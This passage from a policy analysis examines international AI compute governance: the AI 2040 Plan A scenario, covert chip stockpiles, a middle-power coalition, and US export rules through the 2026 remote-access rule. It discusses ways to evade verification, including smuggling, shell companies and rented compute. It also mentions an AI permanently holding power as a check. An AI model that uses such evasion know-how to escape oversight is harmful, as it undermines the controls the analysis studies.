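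Building the data centres in a third country also requires that country's consent. In AI 2040, the host countries receive payments, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. For Mongolia, this could be an enormous sum relative to the size of its economy. One reader objected that Mongolia's whole grid supplies about 2 gigawatts, while a single recent training run needed about 1. The reply was that the builders would construct new power stations alongside the data centres. Those stations might well be the most valuable part of the deal for Mongolia, since they could survive even if the chips were destroyed.

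Canada and Mongolia would face very different risks. Canada would be helping an ally seize foreign property. Mongolia would have to help China seize American property, or Chinese forces would do it without its help. Mongolia borders only China and Russia, so the American equipment would have to cross the territory or airspace of one of them. China's permission would be enough while the deal held, but a hostile Russia could close the only other route.

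Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that *AI 2040* itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Not every impairment would end with explosions, but a sensible host would want most of its money early.

A host would also face risks from states outside the deal. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. About a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google and other American technology companies as possible targets in the Gulf.

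Legal scholars told The Intercept (2026) that an attack on a data centre can be lawful if the site is serving a warring party's military operations at that moment and the attacker gains a definite advantage. The host country would have little control over whether its tenant did military work there. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that large data centres are hard to hide and very expensive to defend, and that a strike on one can also cut off civilian services. Plan A requires the data centres to be easy to attack, so the host couldn't protect them better.

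Friedman's main complaint about the scheme is that vulnerable hardware may make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, but a data centre in Mongolia could not survive one, so either side might destroy or seize it during a false alarm for fear of being too late. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, argues that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for months about whether someone had begun a dangerous AI project. A government might also trigger the destruction of the hardware for an unrelated reason, such as its own economy relying less on AI than its rival's.

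Plan A's choice of host countries leaves out most of the states considered here. India and Russia have nuclear weapons, so neither the United States nor China could count on seizing a site there. The Gulf monarchies are more plausible hosts for Chinese hardware, because it would be within reach of American bases.

### The chips that nobody can find

Alexander reports that AI 2040 expects 98.5 percent of existing chips to be located. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help locate many of the others. The table converts the remaining 1.5 percent into H100-equivalents and shows how long these chips would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP at 50 percent utilization if someone gathered them in one place.

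| World total, in H100-equivalents | The untracked 1.5 percent | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 300,000 | 8 days |
| 44 million (implied by Liang's figures for July 2026) | 660,000 | 3.5 days |
| 200 million (the scenario, start of 2029) | 3 million | 19 hours |

The lower current figure looks more plausible. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected growth from about 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, which implies about 26 million in May 2026. Even the smallest stock in the table could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. But many owners in many countries would hold these chips, and few could assemble a large share.

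Smuggling makes the 98.5 percent figure harder to believe. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China is 3.3 percent of the May total, more than twice the share that AI 2040 expects to miss. Sales records are of little use in finding these chips because they name the wrong buyer. Inspectors would have to find them through their electricity use, or China would have to declare them. By 2029 the chips would matter less because they would be old and make up only a third of 1 percent of the scenario's world total.

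The supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI compute China could hide if it prepared for a year before the deal. According to the result quoted in a reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (with 80 percent confidence) without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of later discovery. The branch of the story about such a project uses about 500,000.

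AI 2040 estimates that even this project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. One reader found this baffling, since an open race in the same story gets there in 2031, only a year or so after the pause begins. The AI Futures Project replied that the world would have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research, so the hidden project would have one two-hundredth of the research compute of everyone else. If progress were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years to do what everyone else could do in one. An estimate of little more than a decade already assumes that the project gets a lot of help from published research, or that extra compute brings diminishing returns.

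Plan A tries to limit that help. A hidden project can copy an algorithm as soon as it is published, but not a data centre, so the Consortium slows research into algorithms and lets the supply of chips grow. This strengthens the visible projects without strengthening a hidden one. AI 2040 also expects better lie detectors and monitoring tools to make it possible, by 2040, to be very confident that no hidden project exists.

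The argument fails if someone discovers a way to build very capable AI with few chips. A reader raised this possibility in the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, and the reply was that such leaps have been rare and that nothing in Plan A makes them more likely. That is reasonable, but a rare event could still happen over a decade. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that several team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains very uncertain.

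The supplement's case is about China, but its numbers also apply to a third country that refuses to join. The Emirates had at most about 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, close to the 500,000 in the story. If the supplement is right, a holdout with that much hardware and no new supply would take more than a decade to become dangerous. But it wouldn't have to hide its chips, so it could use them more efficiently than a secret project could.

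### Whether third countries are peripheral

The AI Futures Project's claim that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy" irritates Friedman. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and he expects them to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees, access to technology and a share of the profits. He also thinks AI 2040 treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, even though their governments could say no.

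Alexander describes the chip-making places outside the two powers as tightly controlled client states, and the rest as too weak in AI to matter. The first claim is partly true, as the Dutch and South Korean governments have followed American export rules on chips, though only after negotiation. Whether the second is true depends on what the other countries would need to do. No third country could win a race to superintelligence today, but Plan A needs them to do more than stay out of the race.

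States other than the United States and China hold about 18 percent of the world's AI compute. Even if the two powers opened every data centre on their own territory to inspectors, monitoring would cover only about 82 percent of the total, well short of the 98.5 percent Plan A calls for. If third countries kept inspectors away from just a tenth of their own chips, 1.8 percent of the world's compute would go unmonitored, more than the 1.5 percent Plan A allows worldwide.

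The share is unlikely to shrink much before the deal begins. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will hold 5 percent and other states outside the United States and China 11 percent. Together, that 16 percent of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents would be 32 million, or 64 times the size of the hidden project in the story. Friedman is therefore right that membership for these countries has to be more than a nice gesture, which is what Alexander calls it.

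Third countries would also have to enforce the rules on their own companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how this might go wrong in India. The country's leading AI company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics notice that the company's model has become subtly smarter. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over a model that seems only a little smoother to use.

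The invented story about India illustrates a real weakness. According to a podcast host who commented in the same discussion, Dean has conceded that regulators would have to do the essential part of slowing algorithmic progress, because transparency alone might not be enough. Every member with a capable AI company would then need a competent and honest regulator. The reader who told the story would prefer to restrict chips and the machines that make them, which governments can count.

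Another reader suggested that small countries facing permanent domination by the two powers might threaten the whole world with biological weapons to gain a place in the deal. This is far-fetched for most states, and Russia and India wouldn't need biological weapons because they already have nuclear ones.

### Disputes and surveillance

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an agreement between rivals should narrow the ways they can fight. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a trade dispute procedure that is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying compute, but nothing comparable for deciding what members may do with it. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle ordinary disagreements.

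The essay also explains why a voting procedure is hard to add. If only the United States and China voted, they could deadlock. If other countries also voted, they would hold the deciding votes and could gain real influence, so the two powers would probably resist the change.

One of the scenario's authors replied under the essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He thought transparency and the threat to destroy compute would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise a resolution to each dispute. The critic answered that the lack of structure might stop governments from signing at all.

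That seems the stronger point for a third country. The United States and China can each threaten to wreck the deal if they dislike a decision, so they can manage without formal rules. Saudi Arabia or India would be accepting in advance any ban the two powers later agreed on, with no vote and no court to appeal to. MIRI's draft would give them little more say, but they could at least read its training limits before they joined.

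The other main risk the essay discusses is surveillance. To prove that a data centre isn't secretly training a model, Plan A would let monitors tap its optical cables and read the traffic in plain text. AI 2040 predicts that most of the economy will run on AI, so a government with this access could read almost anything. Plan A would protect some private use by forbidding companies to store records of it, but the full privacy guarantee would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker guarantee would cover another 100 million, and 100 billion would have none.

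The same author replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He added that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. Another commenter doubted that governments would choose that version, since they could agree among themselves to keep the monitoring without the privacy.

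A third country has as much reason to worry about the foreign governments as about its own. If Indian banks and ministries ran their AI in a data centre that American and Chinese auditors could inspect, those auditors might learn a great deal about India. Friedman notes that even the United States and China would have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. They could at least retaliate in kind, because each would have inspectors in the other's buildings, whereas an observer country with no inspectors of its own would have to rely on their promises.

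## A coalition of middle powers that starts without Washington and Beijing

Under MIRI's draft and Plan A, other states join after the United States and China have agreed. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and several co-authors have proposed an agreement that could begin without either country. It is meant for middle powers, which can neither compete in a race to superintelligence nor stop one on their own. Members would accept limits on their own AI research and press everyone else, including the superpowers, to accept them too. The proposal would take its limits and inspections from an existing framework, such as the verification articles in MIRI's draft, and add a way to make reluctant states join.

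### Trade limits, red lines and self-defence

Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The paper cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent because it bars members from trading certain chemicals with non-members.

A state outside the framework would face harsher penalties if it pursued more dangerous research, rising from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the red lines in advance, with a penalty for crossing each, so that governments outside it would know what to expect. Members would impose the penalties together, making it harder for the targeted state to single out one of them for retaliation.

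In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. This resembles the Protective Actions in the draft by Scher and colleagues, except that the draft would usually have the United States and China acting against weaker states, while this plan might have Germany or Brazil claiming a right to attack American or Chinese data centres. The target would dispute that claim, because a treaty does not bind states that have not signed it and the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

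Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), an earlier paper by the same authors, argues that these would be an unreliable deterrent because any red line would be vague and the threat could not be escalated gradually. Barnett is more hopeful about enforcement in general, reasoning that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also act against violators. That reasoning works better for a superpower than for a middle power. A state that could not have trained a frontier model anyway gives up little by promising not to, so its signature is weak evidence that it would risk a war to enforce the agreement.

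The authors hope that force will be unnecessary because membership will become more attractive as the coalition grows. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow. The authors admit that this depends on timing, since a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory.

### Reaching 20 percent

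The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign to show its willingness without angering a superpower by imposing sanctions too weak to work.

Twenty percent of world GDP is about $25.6 trillion, based on the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2026, and 20 percent of the world's population is about 1.65 billion people. The states other than the United States and China have 58 percent of GDP and 79 percent of the population, so many combinations of them could meet both conditions. The table uses market exchange rates and the latest national population figures.

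| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| India and the European Union | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 29.9% | 9.3% |
| The same group with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 33.8% | 21.1% |
| India alone | 3.2% | 17.4% |
| The Emirates and Saudi Arabia | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Russia | 2.2% | 1.8% |

India and the EU could bring the agreement into force by themselves, with India contributing most of the population and the EU most of the GDP. Without India, a coalition of rich allies easily passes the GDP test but has less than half the population it needs. It could make up the difference by recruiting Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, but it would need all four.

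India could therefore demand major concessions for signing. Russia had similar leverage over the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could take effect only when its members accounted for enough of the industrial countries' emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol needed Russia's ratification. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. India has long objected to treaties that bind states unequally, but the coalition's treaty would at least put the same limits on every member.

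The Emirates and Saudi Arabia would rarely determine whether a coalition reached the thresholds, although their role in AI is much larger. The Emirates have about 0.5 percent of world GDP and 0.15 percent of the population. But if they had 600,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, the upper estimate given earlier, that would be a sixth of the compute outside the United States and China, even by the May 2026 count.

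Kyoto's threshold counted emissions, which the treaty limited. The middle-power agreement would count GDP and population, which are poor measures of a country's role in the chip industry. If the Netherlands stayed out of a coalition of India and the EU, the coalition's share of GDP would fall to 19.9 percent. The Emirates could make up for the lost GDP by joining, which would bring the share back to 20.4 percent, but they are a customer of Nvidia, while the Netherlands has the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines.

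### What the coalition could withhold

In its post on states outside its agreement, MIRI argues that a partial coalition can succeed if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. A middle-power coalition would start without American chip designers and cloud companies, so its power over the chip supply would depend mainly on three members.

An embargo by South Korea would probably do harm fastest, because the leading chips for training AI need high-bandwidth memory and American buyers could then get it only from Micron. An embargo by the Netherlands would work more slowly, since the ASML machines already in factories would keep running as long as their owners could maintain them. Taiwan could stop most production of AI chips, but it relies on American weapons to deter China, so it would be very unlikely to join a coalition meant to pressure both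 countries.

Even with all three, the coalition would only gain time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers would build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". The chips already in American and Chinese data centres would keep working in the meantime.

Without any of the three, the coalition would have little AI hardware to withhold. Its members could refuse to buy American AI services, provide sites for data centres or invest in AI companies. These measures would cost the companies money but would not stop a training run in the United States. The coalition would soon have to move to a broad embargo on ordinary trade, which would also hurt its members. Washington could respond by cutting off the members' supply of chips.

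### The Vassal's Wager

The authors propose this difficult course because they think the usual alternative, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", is worse. In that alternative, a middle power allies itself with one superpower, helps it win the race and hopes for good treatment afterwards.

The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war with its rivals. The patron must then respect its ally's sovereignty, although nothing would compel it to. If, for illustration, each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the wager would have about a 24 percent chance of success.

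Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes alignment with a superpower more favourably. It lists alignment as one of four options, along with specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing resources with other states and hedging between suppliers. Its example is the Emirates, which used their capital, energy and location to win American data centres and access to advanced models. Chatham House calls them a valued partner, "not a vassal state".

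The two papers disagree mostly about how powerful AI will become. If it remains a technology that needs money, power stations and customers, the Emirates will still have something to offer. But if one superpower gains an overwhelming military and economic advantage, it will no longer need to bargain for their cooperation. Chatham House takes no position on which future is likelier. It describes aligning with a superpower as a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. It advises governments to put the terms in writing and keep a way out, but neither precaution would help much against a state with superintelligence.

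### Bargaining for access to American systems

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, suggests bargaining harder with Washington. Its plan is mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They would help the United States stay ahead of China and insist on continued access to frontier AI in return.

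The middle powers could build secure data centres for American AI companies, buy shares in those companies and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. They would also need a credible alternative, in practice China. If Washington denied them access, they would threaten to send chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke its promise.

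Forethought adds a fallback in case this leverage runs out. The middle powers would press the United States to train superintelligence that refuses to help the US crush other countries. For this to be truly binding, the United States might have to hand military and political power to an AI permanently, which Forethought admits could seem insane to Americans.

The Gulf states and India could follow some of this advice, since they can offer sites, investment or customers, but they have no advanced chips to redirect. A deal between Washington and Beijing would also weaken the strategy, which depends on the race that a compute regime is meant to stop. Forethought thinks middle powers should demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, but by then they would have spent years helping it gain that lead.

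Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* also favours coordination among middle powers, as well as trades between them and the leading AI states. But he fears that governments that underestimate AI will drift into dependence on America's adversaries or find reasons to obstruct AI progress, and the middle-power agreement would obstruct that progress deliberately. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* includes a milder form of cooperation, in which middle powers commit to buying one another's AI products. When their interests match Washington's, they could do this inside Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and otherwise outside it.

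### Pooling compute to build frontier models

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models of their own. The memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, formerly principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. It calls these states "bridge powers" because they have talent, data and some computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone.

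The argument for pooling is that countries can split the cost of a single training run, which does not depend on how many people will use the model. Each country must still pay for its own citizens' everyday use. The memo projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. These projections may be low, since the memo puts the leading run of 2026 at about $1.1 billion, while one of its notes records that Anthropic's chief executive expected $5 billion to $10 billion.

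By the memo's count, large clusters in the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, and those in the rest of the G7 had 79,000 combined. The count includes only a small part of the world's compute, so the ratio of about 14 to 1 is more useful than the totals. At 50 percent utilization, 79,000 H100-equivalents linked together could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. But staying at the frontier also takes many experiments and failed runs, so the partners would need much more compute. Abecassis and colleagues rely on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

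Those chips would come mostly from American companies. The memo says in a note that sufficient computing power means "U.S.-produced GPUs" in practice, and that Europe's plans assume continued access to them. A partnership meant to protect its members from American pressure would therefore need American permission to grow. It could still give them more control over the models they use, which would help if Washington is willing to sell chips but might restrict access to the best American AI.

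Forethought advises against this course because catching up with the United States looks very hard. Success would also make it harder to limit training, because any deal between the United States and China would then have to include a third group of states with a frontier programme to protect. Under the middle-power agreement, the same governments would instead renounce such a programme and try to stop everyone else's.

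### Pressure on one member at a time

One reader raised perhaps the most serious objection to that agreement. The plan is for members to share the burden of retaliation, but the United States can deal with each government separately and make early defection attractive. China can do the same in its own ways.

Such pressure would be most effective on countries the coalition needs to meet its thresholds. Washington could keep a coalition of India and the EU from taking effect by winning over India alone. If the coalition relied on Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil instead, winning over any one of them would be enough. An offer of chips, a trade deal or help with debt would probably cost a superpower much less than fighting sanctions from a fifth of the world economy.

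One author accepted the point and said the first version had not dealt with it. A later version might impose very heavy penalties on members that defect. But heavier penalties would make a hesitant government more reluctant to sign, especially if it depended on the United States for chips or protection.

The author mainly answered that the agreement needs leaders who believe in the danger. A government would be hard to bribe if it expected superintelligence to kill its citizens or, at best, leave its country under permanent American control. This is probably right, but the proposal then depends on a conviction few governments have shown. Leicht thinks most middle powers do not yet grasp how fast AI is advancing. Amadori can point to more than 70 British politicians from several parties who have asked their prime minister to lead an international ban on superintelligence.

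## US chip export rules from country tiers to separate deals

MIRI's draft, Plan A and the middle-power agreement are all proposals, but American export law already limits who can buy AI chips, even when the chips are made and sold outside the United States. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan to an American design may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, before it can go to Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur. The buyers' governments never agreed to these rules and have no vote on them.

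Under President Biden, BIS wrote one set of terms for the whole world. The Trump administration dropped it days before companies had to comply, and has since dealt with countries mostly one at a time.

### Three tiers of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains how the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier held 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies could buy as many chips as they liked. The bottom tier held countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and BIS would refuse licences for them by default. The middle tier held all other countries, including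 India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates as well as Israel, Switzerland and Yemen.

A middle-tier country could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. It could double that limit by signing an agreement with the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Small orders did not count towards the limit, and any one buyer could receive up to 1,699 H100-equivalents a year without a licence.

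For larger projects, a company from a middle-tier country could apply to become an approved operator, which would let it hold up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and about 320,000 by the end of 2027. It had to meet strict security standards and show that it was cutting its ties with Chinese suppliers, and four federal departments had to approve the application. BIS also strongly encouraged applicants to get an assurance from their own government first.

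Companies from the top tier could get a single approval covering nearly the whole world. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States, at least three-quarters in the top tier as a whole, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Even with the 7 percent limit, the five largest American owners could together have put about 1 million H100-equivalents in a single middle-tier country, twenty times that country's own allocation. This estimate applies their share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to the world total for May 2026. A Gulf government could have hosted a great deal of American compute under this rule while controlling little itself.

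The table shows what each limit would have allowed if someone had put all the chips in one place and trained at 50 percent utilization.

| Limit for the middle tier | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's yearly purchases without a licence | 1,699 | 14 days | 3.8 years |
| A country's allocation through 2027 | 49,901 | 11 hours | 47 days |
| The same, doubled by an agreement | 99,802 | 6 hours | 23 days |
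| One approved local operator, end of 2027 | About 320,000 | 1.8 hours | 7 days |

These caps would have been far too loose for MIRI, whose limit is 10^24 FLOP. They look generous even for the rule's own purpose, which CSIS describes as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind a frontier set at 10^26 FLOP. A country that pooled its whole allocation could have completed a training run of that size in seven weeks, though in practice many buyers would have shared the chips. The caps would also have tightened as hardware improved, because BIS measured them in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. By that measure, the allocation came to about 13,200 of the newer GB300 chips. The United States has since issued licences in the Gulf for 35,000 GB300s at a time, more than two and a half times what the rule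 would have allowed a whole country over three years.

Under the rule, approved operators from the top tier had to notify the authorities when they trained an advanced model, and BIS controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. But a company in California could train a model of any size, so the rule affected where frontier training took place rather than how much took place.

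### The case for tiers and the case against

One argument for the tiers was that capping each country's imports would leave fewer spare chips to smuggle to China, without requiring BIS to track every chip. Malaysia is the obvious example, since its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, with Chinese companies among the largest tenants. But the exemption for small orders weakened this argument. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that a buyer could set up shell companies. Thirty of them, each buying the maximum exempt amount, would have exceeded the national cap in one year. Carnegie proposed lowering the exemption to about 300 H100-equivalents.

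The other argument was that published terms were easier to administer. A government knew what it could have and what it would need to do to get more. Without such terms, Carnegie warned, American officials would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. Under Biden, officials had spent months on one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and had failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirates. Officials in a hurry might also give away too much, or trade chips for unrelated favours such as soybean purchases.

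Critics objected first to the list of countries. Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly support American security policy, were in the middle tier. So were Israel and India, both of which complained. CSIS thought the insult of being placed there mattered even to countries that would never have built a frontier model, because they were being forbidden to try. Carnegie agreed with some of this criticism but wanted to repair the tiers rather than scrap them. It would have admitted the whole EU and Israel to the top tier, raised India's cap, and told middle-tier governments that they could earn promotion.

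Huawei's limitations as a supplier weaken the objection that restricted buyers would turn to China, at least for hardware. CSIS put Huawei one or two generations behind Nvidia and did not expect it to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's 2026 output suggests that CSIS was right.

CSIS worried more that middle-tier countries might gradually build a modest AI industry together, good enough to make them less dependent on Washington. They would also have a reason to prefer open models, because BIS did not control weights that a developer had already published, and China is the leading contributor of open models. Nobody can check these predictions, since the rule never came into force. But they apply to compute limits generally, whoever sets them, because a state that expects to be permanently behind has a motive to build around the limits.

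### What the withdrawal left in place

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. In July 2026, the administration said it planned no replacement.

The withdrawal affected the four states differently because older controls stayed in place. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and other states in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because BIS feared that the chips would go on to China. The Diffusion Rule would have waived this requirement for some Gulf buyers, and CSIS expected the Emirates, among other countries, to welcome it. Without the rule, Gulf governments again had to seek approval for each large shipment, which gave the White House more bargaining power. India had faced no such licence requirement before 2025, so the withdrawal only removed its cap. Nothing changed for Russia,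 which was already under embargo and heavy sanctions.

Carnegie had warned that Washington would lose its leverage over swing states if it simply repealed the country tiers. That happened with India for a while, but Washington kept its leverage in the Gulf because the 2023 controls remained in force.

### The American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica

The Trump administration also began to promote the exports that its predecessor had rationed. An executive order in July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for foreign markets. The government supports those it selects with diplomacy and federal finance, but the sellers must still comply with export controls. A country that buys a package gets a working AI industry quickly, but most of it comes from suppliers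 subject to American law.

The program puts more chips abroad, which makes some of a future inspectorate's work harder. But the chips will probably sit in large, well-documented sites, where inspectors could find them more easily than chips bought through small dealers.

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a group of countries that promise to cooperate on supply chains, from minerals through chips to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the Emirates followed in January 2026 and India in February. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the founding meeting without signing. Members do not limit their own AI training or admit inspectors, and they get no guaranteed supply of chips.

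For the plans considered earlier, the membership matters more than the text. A middle-power coalition would need South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan for its leverage over chips, and all three have been working with Washington to secure the supply. India has also signed.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left it unclear whether an earlier licence requirement still applied. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer was in another country. The uncertainty arose because the Diffusion Rule dealt with the same sales, and BIS had stopped enforcing it. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in places like Malaysia had been able to buy high-end processors.

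On 31 May 2026, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai or Bengaluru needs a licence just as its parent in Shenzhen would. The same is true of Russian-owned companies, because the requirement covers every country under a US arms embargo, as well as Macau. A law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), treats the guidance as clarifying an ambiguous rule rather than adding a new restriction.

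BIS was more lenient about chips already in use. It let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep running them until further notice, though Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that BIS did not define the phrase.

None of this stopped a Chinese company from renting access to chips. Since 2009, BIS had held that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. An Emirati or Malaysian company could buy the chips lawfully, keep them in its own building and let a laboratory in Beijing train models on them.

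### The rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of that gap on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located". BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal.

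"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At 50 percent utilization, that many chips would take 31 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and more than eight years to reach 10^26. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to pass MIRI's training limit within about a month, but far too few for a frontier run. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings.

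The rule also covers chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre later takes on Chinese customers and passes the threshold, its owner or operator must get a licence. Owners or operators of data centres already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face export restrictions.

BIS made two exemptions. The first covers commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. This could matter a great deal to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which CSIS expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

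The second belongs to a separate part of the rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, but they must still follow the rule on Chinese customers. An American cloud company in Abu Dhabi, like an Emirati one, would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer.

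India, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are not on the list of five. The next table compares the position of these three countries and Russia with the position they would have had under the Diffusion Rule.

| State | Under the Diffusion Rule | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Capped, with room for approved operators | Licensing by destination, with separate terms in a rule of July 2026; remote-access rule |
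| Saudi Arabia | Capped, with room for approved operators | Licensing by destination; remote-access rule |
| India | Capped, with room for approved operators | No general licence requirement; remote-access rule |
| Russia | Presumed refusal | Embargo continues; Russian companies count as restricted customers of data centres abroad |

The change is probably largest for Indian operators. An Indian company could previously buy Nvidia chips without a licence and rent them to anyone it liked. Now it has to find out who owns its customers, directly or indirectly, and it needs US permission before supplying much computing power to Chinese or Russian ones. Gulf operators already had to satisfy BIS before they got their chips, so the rule mainly adds duties that continue after delivery. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they offer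 to restricted customers from the rest. An operator that wanted a few Chinese customers could presumably serve them from a small, unconnected cluster.

Russia's place on the embargo list has received less attention than China's. As written, the rule bars Russian developers from renting large amounts of American hardware in India or the Gulf without BIS approval. That removes the easiest way for Russia to make up for its chip shortage.

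Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it might consider penalties including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under export law. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Carnegie predicted in May 2025 that if the United States put controls on South-East Asia, smuggling might move to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Brazil's presence on the list fits that prediction. If smuggling moves to India, the commerce secretary could extend the licence requirement there without writing a new framework.

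### Nvidia stops shipments to South-East Asia

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The halt may last only until the companies have worked out how to comply with the rule.

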